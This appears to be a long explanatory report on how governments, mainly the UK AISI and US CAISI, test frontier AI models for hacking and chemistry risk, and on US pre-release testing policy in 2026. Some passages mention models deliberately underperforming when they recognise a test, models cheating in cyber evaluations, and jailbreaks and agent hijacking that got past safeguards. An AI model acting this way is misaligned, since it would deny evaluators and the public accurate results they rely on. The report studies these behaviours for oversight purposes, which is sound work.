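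Taylor argues that powerful systems need safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". Secret questions seem to conflict with this, but a tester can reconcile the two by publishing the method, the scoring rules and some sample questions while keeping the other questions secret.

Test questions are also hard to keep secret, because a company that runs its model on its own servers receives every question during the test. The developer may not want to hand over the model, however. NIST has partnered with OpenMined, a non-profit whose software, PySyft, lets people analyze data that stays with its owner. The partners want to use PySyft for evaluations that protect both the developer's model and the data owner's files.

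The American centre, CAISI, has also begun to write guidance on how others should test models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a voluntary draft guide in January 2026. The guide covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It deals with tests that a computer can run and score without people. These tests are easy to repeat but can't measure everything a government wants to know.

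### How much does a model help a person?

A model's score on a chemistry exam is only an indirect measure of how much it would help someone with bad intentions. That person might have found the same answers in a textbook, or might not understand the model's advice. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore recommends asking what risk a model adds to the tools a person already has. A model might add risk by removing one particular obstacle, for example by making the work faster or reducing the expertise it takes.

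An uplift study directly measures how much an AI model helps people complete tasks. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups, give one group an AI model and the other only the usual resources, and set both the same tasks. The difference between their success rates is the uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, compared novices using language models with novices using only the internet on biology tasks.

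Such studies need a lot of people. Suppose 50 people each attempt one task with a model and 50 others do so without one. If 24 succeed with the model and 16 without it, the uplift is 16 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is nearly 10 points, so the researchers couldn't rule out that the model made no difference. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the standard error would fall to about 5 points, and chance would be unlikely to explain the difference.

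People in the comparison group, who are supposed to have "only the internet", may get help from a model anyway because ordinary search engines now show AI-generated answers. This would make the uplift look smaller. Recruiting hundreds of people can also take months, and developers may release a better model before the results are ready. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills and have to argue that the results also apply to making a weapon.

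On 24 November 2026, CAISSI published a draft guide to uplift studies, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The "SI" in the title means AI. Comments are open until 22 February 2027. Agreed methods would be useful because a difference in who takes part, or in how much time they get, can be enough to change a study's result.

### DualChem and the limits of "in-house"

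CAISSI's most recent benchmark, DualChem, came out of a partnership with Scale AI, an American company that sells training data and testing services. The two signed a research agreement in February 2025, and Scale published DualChem, the partnership's first result, in October 2026.

DualChem has 600 questions about laboratory chemistry that are "dual-use", meaning the same answer could help with honest research or something harmful. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) gives the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein. Earlier safety tests often used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to refuse without understanding chemistry. Dual-use questions are harder to handle, because a model that refused all 600 could not help a student whose experiment had gone wrong.

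*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models answered about 50 percent of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67 percent. The models often recognised that a question was dual-use and then answered it anyway, so recognising a risk had little relation to refusing. Their ratings of risk severity also agreed only weakly with those of human experts.

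Scale also measured uplift. People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry got about 32 percent of the tasks right without a model and about 48 percent with one. That gain is substantial, but Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much help a novice could get, and someone with a chemistry degree is hardly a novice. A person without one might gain more, because they have more to learn, or less, because they can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Scale did not report the number of participants in its announcement, so readers can't judge how precise the 16-point gain is.

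The government helped plan this work, but Scale did most of it. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy. Experts from CAISSI and elsewhere in the government advised on the scope and the categories of question. Scale had chemists write the questions and people with doctoral-level expertise review them. It also tested the models and announced the findings. Fenkell said the government should interpret the results and make any policy decisions.

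The state helped design DualChem, and a company, Scale, built it. This is a sensible way to get 600 expert questions quickly, and few governments could produce them alone. But Scale also works for private clients, and Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 percent of the company in June 2025. The government could keep builder and evaluator apart, as DARPA did in SemaFor, by having CAISSI's own staff, or another body with no stake in a developer, run the questions on new models.

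Inspect relies on outsiders too. Its creator, JJ Allaire, founded Meridian Labs, and many of the contributors have no connection with the British government. AISI is still in a safer position than CAISSI, because Inspect's licence allows it to continue the work if everyone else leaves. An open licence would not solve the problem for DualChem, because its value, according to Fenkell, depends on models never having seen the questions. The government would need its own copy and people able to write replacement questions.

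### What a failed test leaves open

Even if the agent had failed all ten attempts to break into the server, it might still have been capable of doing so. A model with a true success rate of 1 percent would fail ten times in a row about 90 percent of the time, but an attacker who made 300 attempts with it would have a 95 percent chance of getting in at least once. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still have about a 6 percent chance of failing all ten.

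More attempts reduce this uncertainty but leave a larger one about what the model can do outside the test. A hundred failures in a row suggest that the success rate is below about 3 percent, but only with the same prompt, tools and step limit. Soon after the model's release, somebody may find a better prompt or build software that helps it plan, and the model could then do things it never did in testing, without being retrained. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, in which case extra attempts would just produce more failures.

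Testers can make a negative result more convincing, though they can't prove that a model lacks an ability. They can switch off the safeguards, give the agent better tools than an attacker is likely to have, and have specialists spend weeks improving the prompts. They can also test easier steps. If the agent can't list the services running on the server, its failure to break in is much less likely to be bad luck. Inspect also lets a person attempt the same task in the same environment, which can rule out the possibility that the agent failed because the task was impossible.

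A success is stronger evidence, since the agent did complete that task. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned NIST in 2024 that people easily mistake success at one task for a more general ability. An agent that breaks into an unmonitored practice server may fail against a company whose security staff notice the intrusion and disconnect it. NIST has acknowledged that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid.

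Because of these limits, no test could certify that a model is incapable of helping someone make a chemical weapon, so no developer could satisfy a law that required such proof. Lawmakers could instead set a maximum score on a particular test and specify the tools, safeguards and number of attempts in advance. Developers would then know whether their models complied. They would also have a reason to train their models to do badly on that test, so the testers would have to keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly.

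## What have government testers found, and what changed because of it?

For its first two years, the British institute, AISI, shared most of its test results only within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). It has since published detailed results on several named models. CAISI, the American centre now called CAISSI, has published a series of evaluations of Chinese models. Much of this work is about hacking, where testers can check fairly easily whether an attack succeeded.

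### An attack that would take an expert 20 hours

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview so dangerous that when it announced the model in April 2026, it also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that some people thought the company was exaggerating. Their suspicion was reasonable, since a developer can profit from a reputation for building powerful models. AISI doesn't sell models, and it had been testing the hacking abilities of several companies' models since 2023.

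AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag puzzles, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time. These puzzles are meant for people with at least ten years' experience in cybersecurity, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

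Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real attacker has to chain many steps together. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and needs 32 steps to go from exploring it to fully controlling it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the test, in 3 of its 10 attempts. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts progress in failed attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, only a little more than Opus 4.6's overall average, so most of its lead came from the three attempts it completed.

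The network was easier to attack than a well-run company's would be, because nobody was defending it and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. The model failed on Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure provides little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

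AISI soon received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck. Finishing Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

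In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. This is a reason to be cautious about high scores, because a completed task is weaker evidence of hacking skill if the model found a shortcut that the testers hadn't intended.

### A trend too fast for the test

AISI measures progress by the length of task a model can complete reliably. It timed human experts on over a third of its puzzles and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's results across the whole set to work out the length of task at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. This "time horizon" was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

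In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Leaving out any one model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results on software engineering tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. At the February rate, a horizon of 16 minutes would take nearly two years to reach eight hours. Mythos Preview came out little more than six months after Sonnet 4.5 and solved all six of AISI's puzzles rated at eight hours or more on every attempt. That comparison slightly exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the strongest model at hacking when it came out. Six puzzles are also a small sample, and AISI had timed few people on them.

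AISI can't tell how far above the trend the two models are, because its longest puzzle takes an expert only 12 hours. It also had to limit each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), because without the limit the best models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The institute is now building harder tests that include active defenders.

The government's visible response to these findings was to issue advice. AISI urged organisations to install security updates regularly, restrict access to their systems and keep thorough logs. The government's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance on using AI models to find vulnerabilities. Most of this was already good advice before Mythos Preview existed, and the test results don't show how many organisations followed it. But the results gave officials a reason for urgency that didn't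 depend on Anthropic's own claims.

Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, took AISI's analysis as support for Anthropic's claims. He also cited Drew Breunig's observation that the model got further the more tokens AISI paid for. If that continues, defenders will have to spend more on finding their own weaknesses than attackers spend on exploiting them.

The sceptics also had a point when they noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks. AISI found the same on The Last Ones, where GPT-5.5 also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's model was therefore less unusual than its launch suggested, though the fact that a second company had the ability does not make the ability small. A tester that runs the same exercise on both companies' models can settle this kind of dispute much better than either company can.

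### Weaknesses that companies fixed

Testing has changed models most directly when developers cooperated. Government testers found weaknesses in the safeguards of models before and after release, and the developers fixed them. AISI describes its model security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as an ongoing voluntary collaboration.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together results from two years of testing. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the report found that safeguards were improving, but testers could still get round those of every system they tried. Protection also varied between companies. One measure of progress is how long AISI's specialists take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. A longer search makes misuse harder, even if the search eventually succeeds.

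It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from government testing. The companies employ their own testers, who might have found the same faults later. But government testers may know more about some dangers, and CAISI has built some of its private tests with other federal agencies. Outsiders can't judge how much that expertise added, because the details are kept secret to avoid helping attackers.

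The fixes also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. A company can improve the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the company can't recall it and users can remove its safeguards.

### Two months behind, or eight?

DeepSeek's own results suggested that its open-weight model V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. In an evaluation published in May 2026, CAISI found that the model performed more like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

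The scores below help explain the disagreement. V4 Pro is close to Opus 4.6 on the first four tests but 14 to 17 points behind on the last three, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report.

| Test | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (science) | Yes | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
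| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 Pro may have seen some of the public questions in training, but that can't fully explain the gap, because the model also did badly on the hacking test, which is public. The mathematics and science tests may simply be too easy to separate strong models, since several score above 90 percent. DeepSeek also chose which results to report, whereas CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results. A faulty set-up is unlikely to account for the gap, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond.

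To turn all these scores into a number of months, CAISI used item response theory, a method from research on school exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. A model's chance of solving a task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50 percent when ability and difficulty are equal. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results.

CAISI then put the models' abilities on a scale where a 200-point lead multiplies the odds of success by about three. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

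The eight-month figure is a better guide to V4 Pro's abilities than tests chosen by the company selling the model, but it depends on CAISI's decision to give five subjects equal weight. If mathematics had counted for more, V4 Pro would have looked closer to the American models. AISI tested only hacking and found V4 Pro comparable on the puzzles to a leading model released five months earlier.

### Which American models, and in whose interest?

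The choice of comparison models can matter as much as the choice of tests. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, still lagged behind leading American models. In the same table, it beat gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on seven of the eight tests, and CAISI acknowledged that it had advanced the open-weight frontier. Someone who wants the most capable model will care about the comparison with the leading American models, but a company that needs to run a model on its own computers will care more about the comparison with gpt-oss.

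Critics can also point out that the government has a stake in what its testers find. NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* in September 2025 with a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from their task.

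Lutnick's conclusion goes well beyond these results. The results are a good reason not to give an agent based on one of those models access to a company's email, but they don't show that foreign AI in general is dangerous. CAISI had to evaluate Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan, so it had less freedom than a university would to give American models the same attention.

CAISI later published a price comparison that favoured a Chinese model, which suggests that its testers weren't just looking for bad news about China. In 2025, they had found that an American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In 2026, they compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was neither significantly weaker on public tests nor significantly more expensive per token. V4 Pro still cost less on five of seven tests.

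CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, were mixed as well. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) calls it probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Testers tried 31 publicly known attacks for hijacking an agent, and none worked. CAISI and AISI both found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, but the two institutes work closely together and might not catch each other's mistakes.

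Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI's private coding test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent. Z.ai had published no results on hacking ability, agent hijacking or safeguards. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to develop attack code when testers stated no malicious purpose. Testing what Z.ai had left out was probably more useful to a buyer or a security agency than correcting the coding claim.

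### Kimi K3 and the decision to release

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, in the days before the company planned to release the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that on The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the attack once in 10 attempts.

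The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test built from 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious result of exploiting such a flaw is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the strongest models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which a private tester can't usually arrange. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model whose public version blocks the request.

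Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The assessment led to no obvious action by the developer, but that alone does not make it useless. The main result was reassuring, since Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier, and neither government had said what result would justify asking Moonshot to wait. Moonshot's apparent inaction on the safeguards finding is harder to excuse, because it could have strengthened them before releasing the weights.

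Security teams can also use the results of tests that don't stop a release. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like leading closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If an attack becomes possible with a closed model today, organisations have perhaps half a year before criminals can attempt it with a model that nobody monitors. They may have less, because AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models. In April, for example, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, and Kimi K3 finished it once in July.

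At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro didn't get very far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.6.

### Results that age within weeks

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July 2026, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four weeks later. A detailed measurement of one model can lose much of its value that quickly, although a measurement of the gap between open and closed models should stay useful for longer.

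Z.ai itself warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai acted on its own findings, and the delay was a more concrete step than any that followed the Kimi K3 assessment.

A developer's scores are still hard to compare with a government's, even when both use the same test. Z.ai says on its model page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), that its ExploitBench score pools everything the model achieved across three revisions of a task. Pooling never gives a lower score than averaging the three would. Government scores also vary. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21 percent on ExploitBench in its own assessment and 24 percent in the joint assessment published the same month. A difference of a few points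 between a company's score and a government's is therefore not evidence that either was dishonest.

The outside results on GLM-5.3 took longer. In late October, the private security firm Irregular reported that the model had completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Irregular could test the weights without government help, so a state institute adds less for this model than for an unreleased American one.

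In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). By then, the model had been publicly available to download for about nine weeks.

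## Can a government test AI models without legal power over developers?

Japan's AI Safety Institute could test GLM-5.3 without Z.ai's permission because anyone could download the model. To test an unreleased American model, a government needs either the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it. The United States chose cooperation and still calls its system voluntary. But in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, even though government testers had already examined the safeguards on one of them.

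### What the developer has to provide

Testers need access before release, while the developer can still fix a weakness without interrupting anyone's work. For an open-weight model, this is also the last chance to fix it. Testers also need the version that will be released. If the developer keeps training the model until shortly before launch, a test of an earlier version may miss abilities the model gained later.

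Government testers also need a version without safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of security partners. Testers would need both, because Fable 5 might refuse all their requests, and Mythos 5 wouldn't show how hard it would be for a criminal to get the same help from the public version.

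Time is harder to agree on, because each week of testing can delay a product. Suppose a developer gives testers two weeks. They spend three days connecting the model to their software and four running automated tests, which leaves seven for attacking the safeguards. If a skilled team would need ten days to find a universal jailbreak, these testers will report that they found none. The developer can truthfully repeat this, and customers may take it as proof of safety. Two weeks is also too short for an uplift study.

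With information about training, testers could tell whether the model had already been trained on their questions or on similar tasks. Companies guard this information closely because competitors would also want it.

### Five companies and more than 40 evaluations

The American centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, first gained access to models through agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced them in August 2024. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that would give the centre access to major new models before and after their public release. In return, the centre planned to work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements.

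On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers "frequently" supplied models with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements allowed testing in classified environments, and experts from other parts of government could take part.

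These terms cover two of the testers' needs, early access and models without safeguards. Neither announcement sets a minimum testing period or mentions information about training. Neither mentions a penalty for a company that withholds a model or releases it before the testers finish.

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. That is substantial for a voluntary system, but the total seems to include tests done after release, so the number done before release could be much lower. NIST did not list the models or say how often developers changed a model because of a test.

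### The case for voluntary testing

Ball and Frazier (2026) argued for voluntary testing in *Kicking the Tires*, published the same day as the new agreements. They doubted that the president could lawfully force companies to submit their models.

The most plausible law was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry to meet the needs of national defence. President Biden had used it in a 2023 order to require AI testing, but President Trump later rescinded the order. Ball and Frazier thought the Act's information-gathering powers were a poor fit. These powers let the government inspect a company's books and records, for example to find weak points in a supply chain, which is very different from making it hand over an AI model. They also considered the emergency economic powers law and the Communications Act of 1934, but thought courts would probably reject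 the stretched interpretation that either would need.

Under this alternative, a company would give the centre its model two or three weeks before release. If testers found that the model could threaten critical infrastructure, they would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's director would then judge whether a significant incident was likely to occur imminently. If so, the agency could draw on an existing emergency fund to help local governments, businesses and others find and fix weaknesses in their systems.

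This plan doesn't require the power to stop a release. The test substitutes for a rule by giving defenders a head start, which protects them whether or not the developer changes anything. Two or three weeks is a short head start for a county election office with outdated software, though it is better than none.

Ball and Frazier expected companies to agree to voluntary federal tests because skipping one just before a wave of cyberattacks would look terrible, and because cooperating could prevent stricter rules. The first reason applies mostly to companies with a reputation to protect in the United States. The second works only while companies think stricter rules are a real possibility, so the voluntary system relies partly on the threat of regulation.

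### Thirty days, but before what?

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, which had negotiated the access agreements, had only a consulting role.

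The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to the trusted partners. News reports, including CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, often described this instead as a preview before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government's access would begin no earlier than 1 September. The order sets no timetable for the public release, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that a model could stay with the government and its chosen partners indefinitely.

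Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the order's terms. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), but Trump rejected it over concerns about innovation.

The order includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The disclaimer does not stop agencies from using another law to require either.

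The order also does not specify what happens if the 30 days run out before testers finish, or if the developer rejects their findings. The Brennan Center read the order as apparently allowing the developer to release the model anyway, though the developer might face legal and financial consequences. Anthropic had already faced such consequences by the time the Center published its analysis.

### Fable 5 disappears for 18 days

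The administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of its new models, according to an official quoted by Axios and cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers.

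Government testing does not seem to have prompted the directive. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. According to Anthropic, nobody found a universal jailbreak. The classified test called for in the June order was not due until 1 August, seven weeks after the directive.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique gave access only to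 routine defensive work. It tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it was right to ask what the jailbreak added to what attackers could already get elsewhere. The government could have made its own comparison. Instead, by Anthropic's account, it sent a letter without specific details of its security concern and supplied only verbal evidence.

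Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also wrongly blocked ordinary programming requests more often. The American centre tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reported that the centre's researchers considered both "extraordinarily strong".

If that is accurate, the centre's findings cannot explain why the government considered Fable 5 too dangerous on 12 June but acceptable on 30 June, because the centre's researchers thought well of the safeguards the model had on both dates. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited another basis for lifting the controls, an evaluation by his department's Bureau of Industry and Security of "diversion risks", the chance that a technology will reach people who shouldn't have it. The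 bureau may have used the centre's tests, but the public can't tell how much weight it gave them.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 was back online worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Lutnick announced that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models or transfer them within the country. So for those 18 days, Anthropic formally needed a licence to serve foreign nationals, and in practice this kept the models from Americans as well.

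The directive's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review called export control law "a strained fit" for it. A Biden-era rule would have created a control category for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Ball and Frazier hadn't considered export controls when they examined the president's options in May. Their doubts about his legal powers may have been sound, but they did little to protect a company that chose to comply before negotiating.

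After the dispute, Anthropic promised the government more access than before. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it said it would provide expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, assign technical staff to work with the testers, and supply computing power. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but a tester with no legal powers of its own did get better terms after another part of the same department had shut down Anthropic's main product.

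### GPT-5.6 and the 20 approved customers

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked the company to begin with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. That seems to conflict with the official's account of trying to get Anthropic to pause, unless those talks began after 9 June.

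OpenAI complied on 26 June. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Other accounts suggest that the government was more actively involved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that officials had approved the roughly 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI objected to the process becoming the long-term default, arguing that it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others.

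Testing played a clearer role here than in the Fable case. The government wanted to evaluate the model's security before a wider release, and it supported OpenAI's plans as long as the extra testing raised no concerns. In OpenAI's own tests, the model had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not put together a complete working attack by itself.

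On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved OpenAI's broad launch of GPT-5.6. The delay lasted less than two weeks, which is modest if the testers used it to look for serious weaknesses. But the government didn't publish its results or say what results would have led it to object. GPT-5.6 may have passed a demanding test, or officials may simply have become more comfortable with it.

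A week later, CNBC reported that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the latest frontier models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. The report, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed people. It also included a White House official's denial that the government approves private companies' releases.

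### A finished framework that nobody outside can read

On 3 August the White House said it had finalised the voluntary framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the document, the measures testers would use or the date when companies would start using the framework. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

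Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains why the non-profit sued the Trump administration for its AI testing framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of participating companies. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that by early November the administration had declined to hand over key documents.

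Without the document, outsiders cannot check whether the framework fixes the gaps in the June order. It might set a minimum testing period, or explain what happens when testers and developers disagree. It might also contain a standard for delaying a release, which would help the companies that have seen it predict later decisions, while a smaller developer that hasn't seen it would have to guess.

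### Is it licensing?

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. Conner relies on the sequence of events. The government removed one company's models, and two weeks later OpenAI, a competitor, accepted limits on its own models. OpenAI formally had a choice, but it had just seen what could happen to a developer that went ahead.

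The libertarian Cato Institute reached much the same conclusion from the opposite side of politics. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, calls the approach "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it may be worse than an agency that formally approves models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Londoño also opposes such an agency, but it would at least have to follow a known procedure, give technical reasons and answer to Congress. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate in private over evidence that the public learned about from the press.

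The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval. This uncertainty is a more serious problem than the missing statute. If the government announced a pass mark, companies could prepare for it even without a law. Until it does, a developer with a good test result still doesn't know whether it may release its model.

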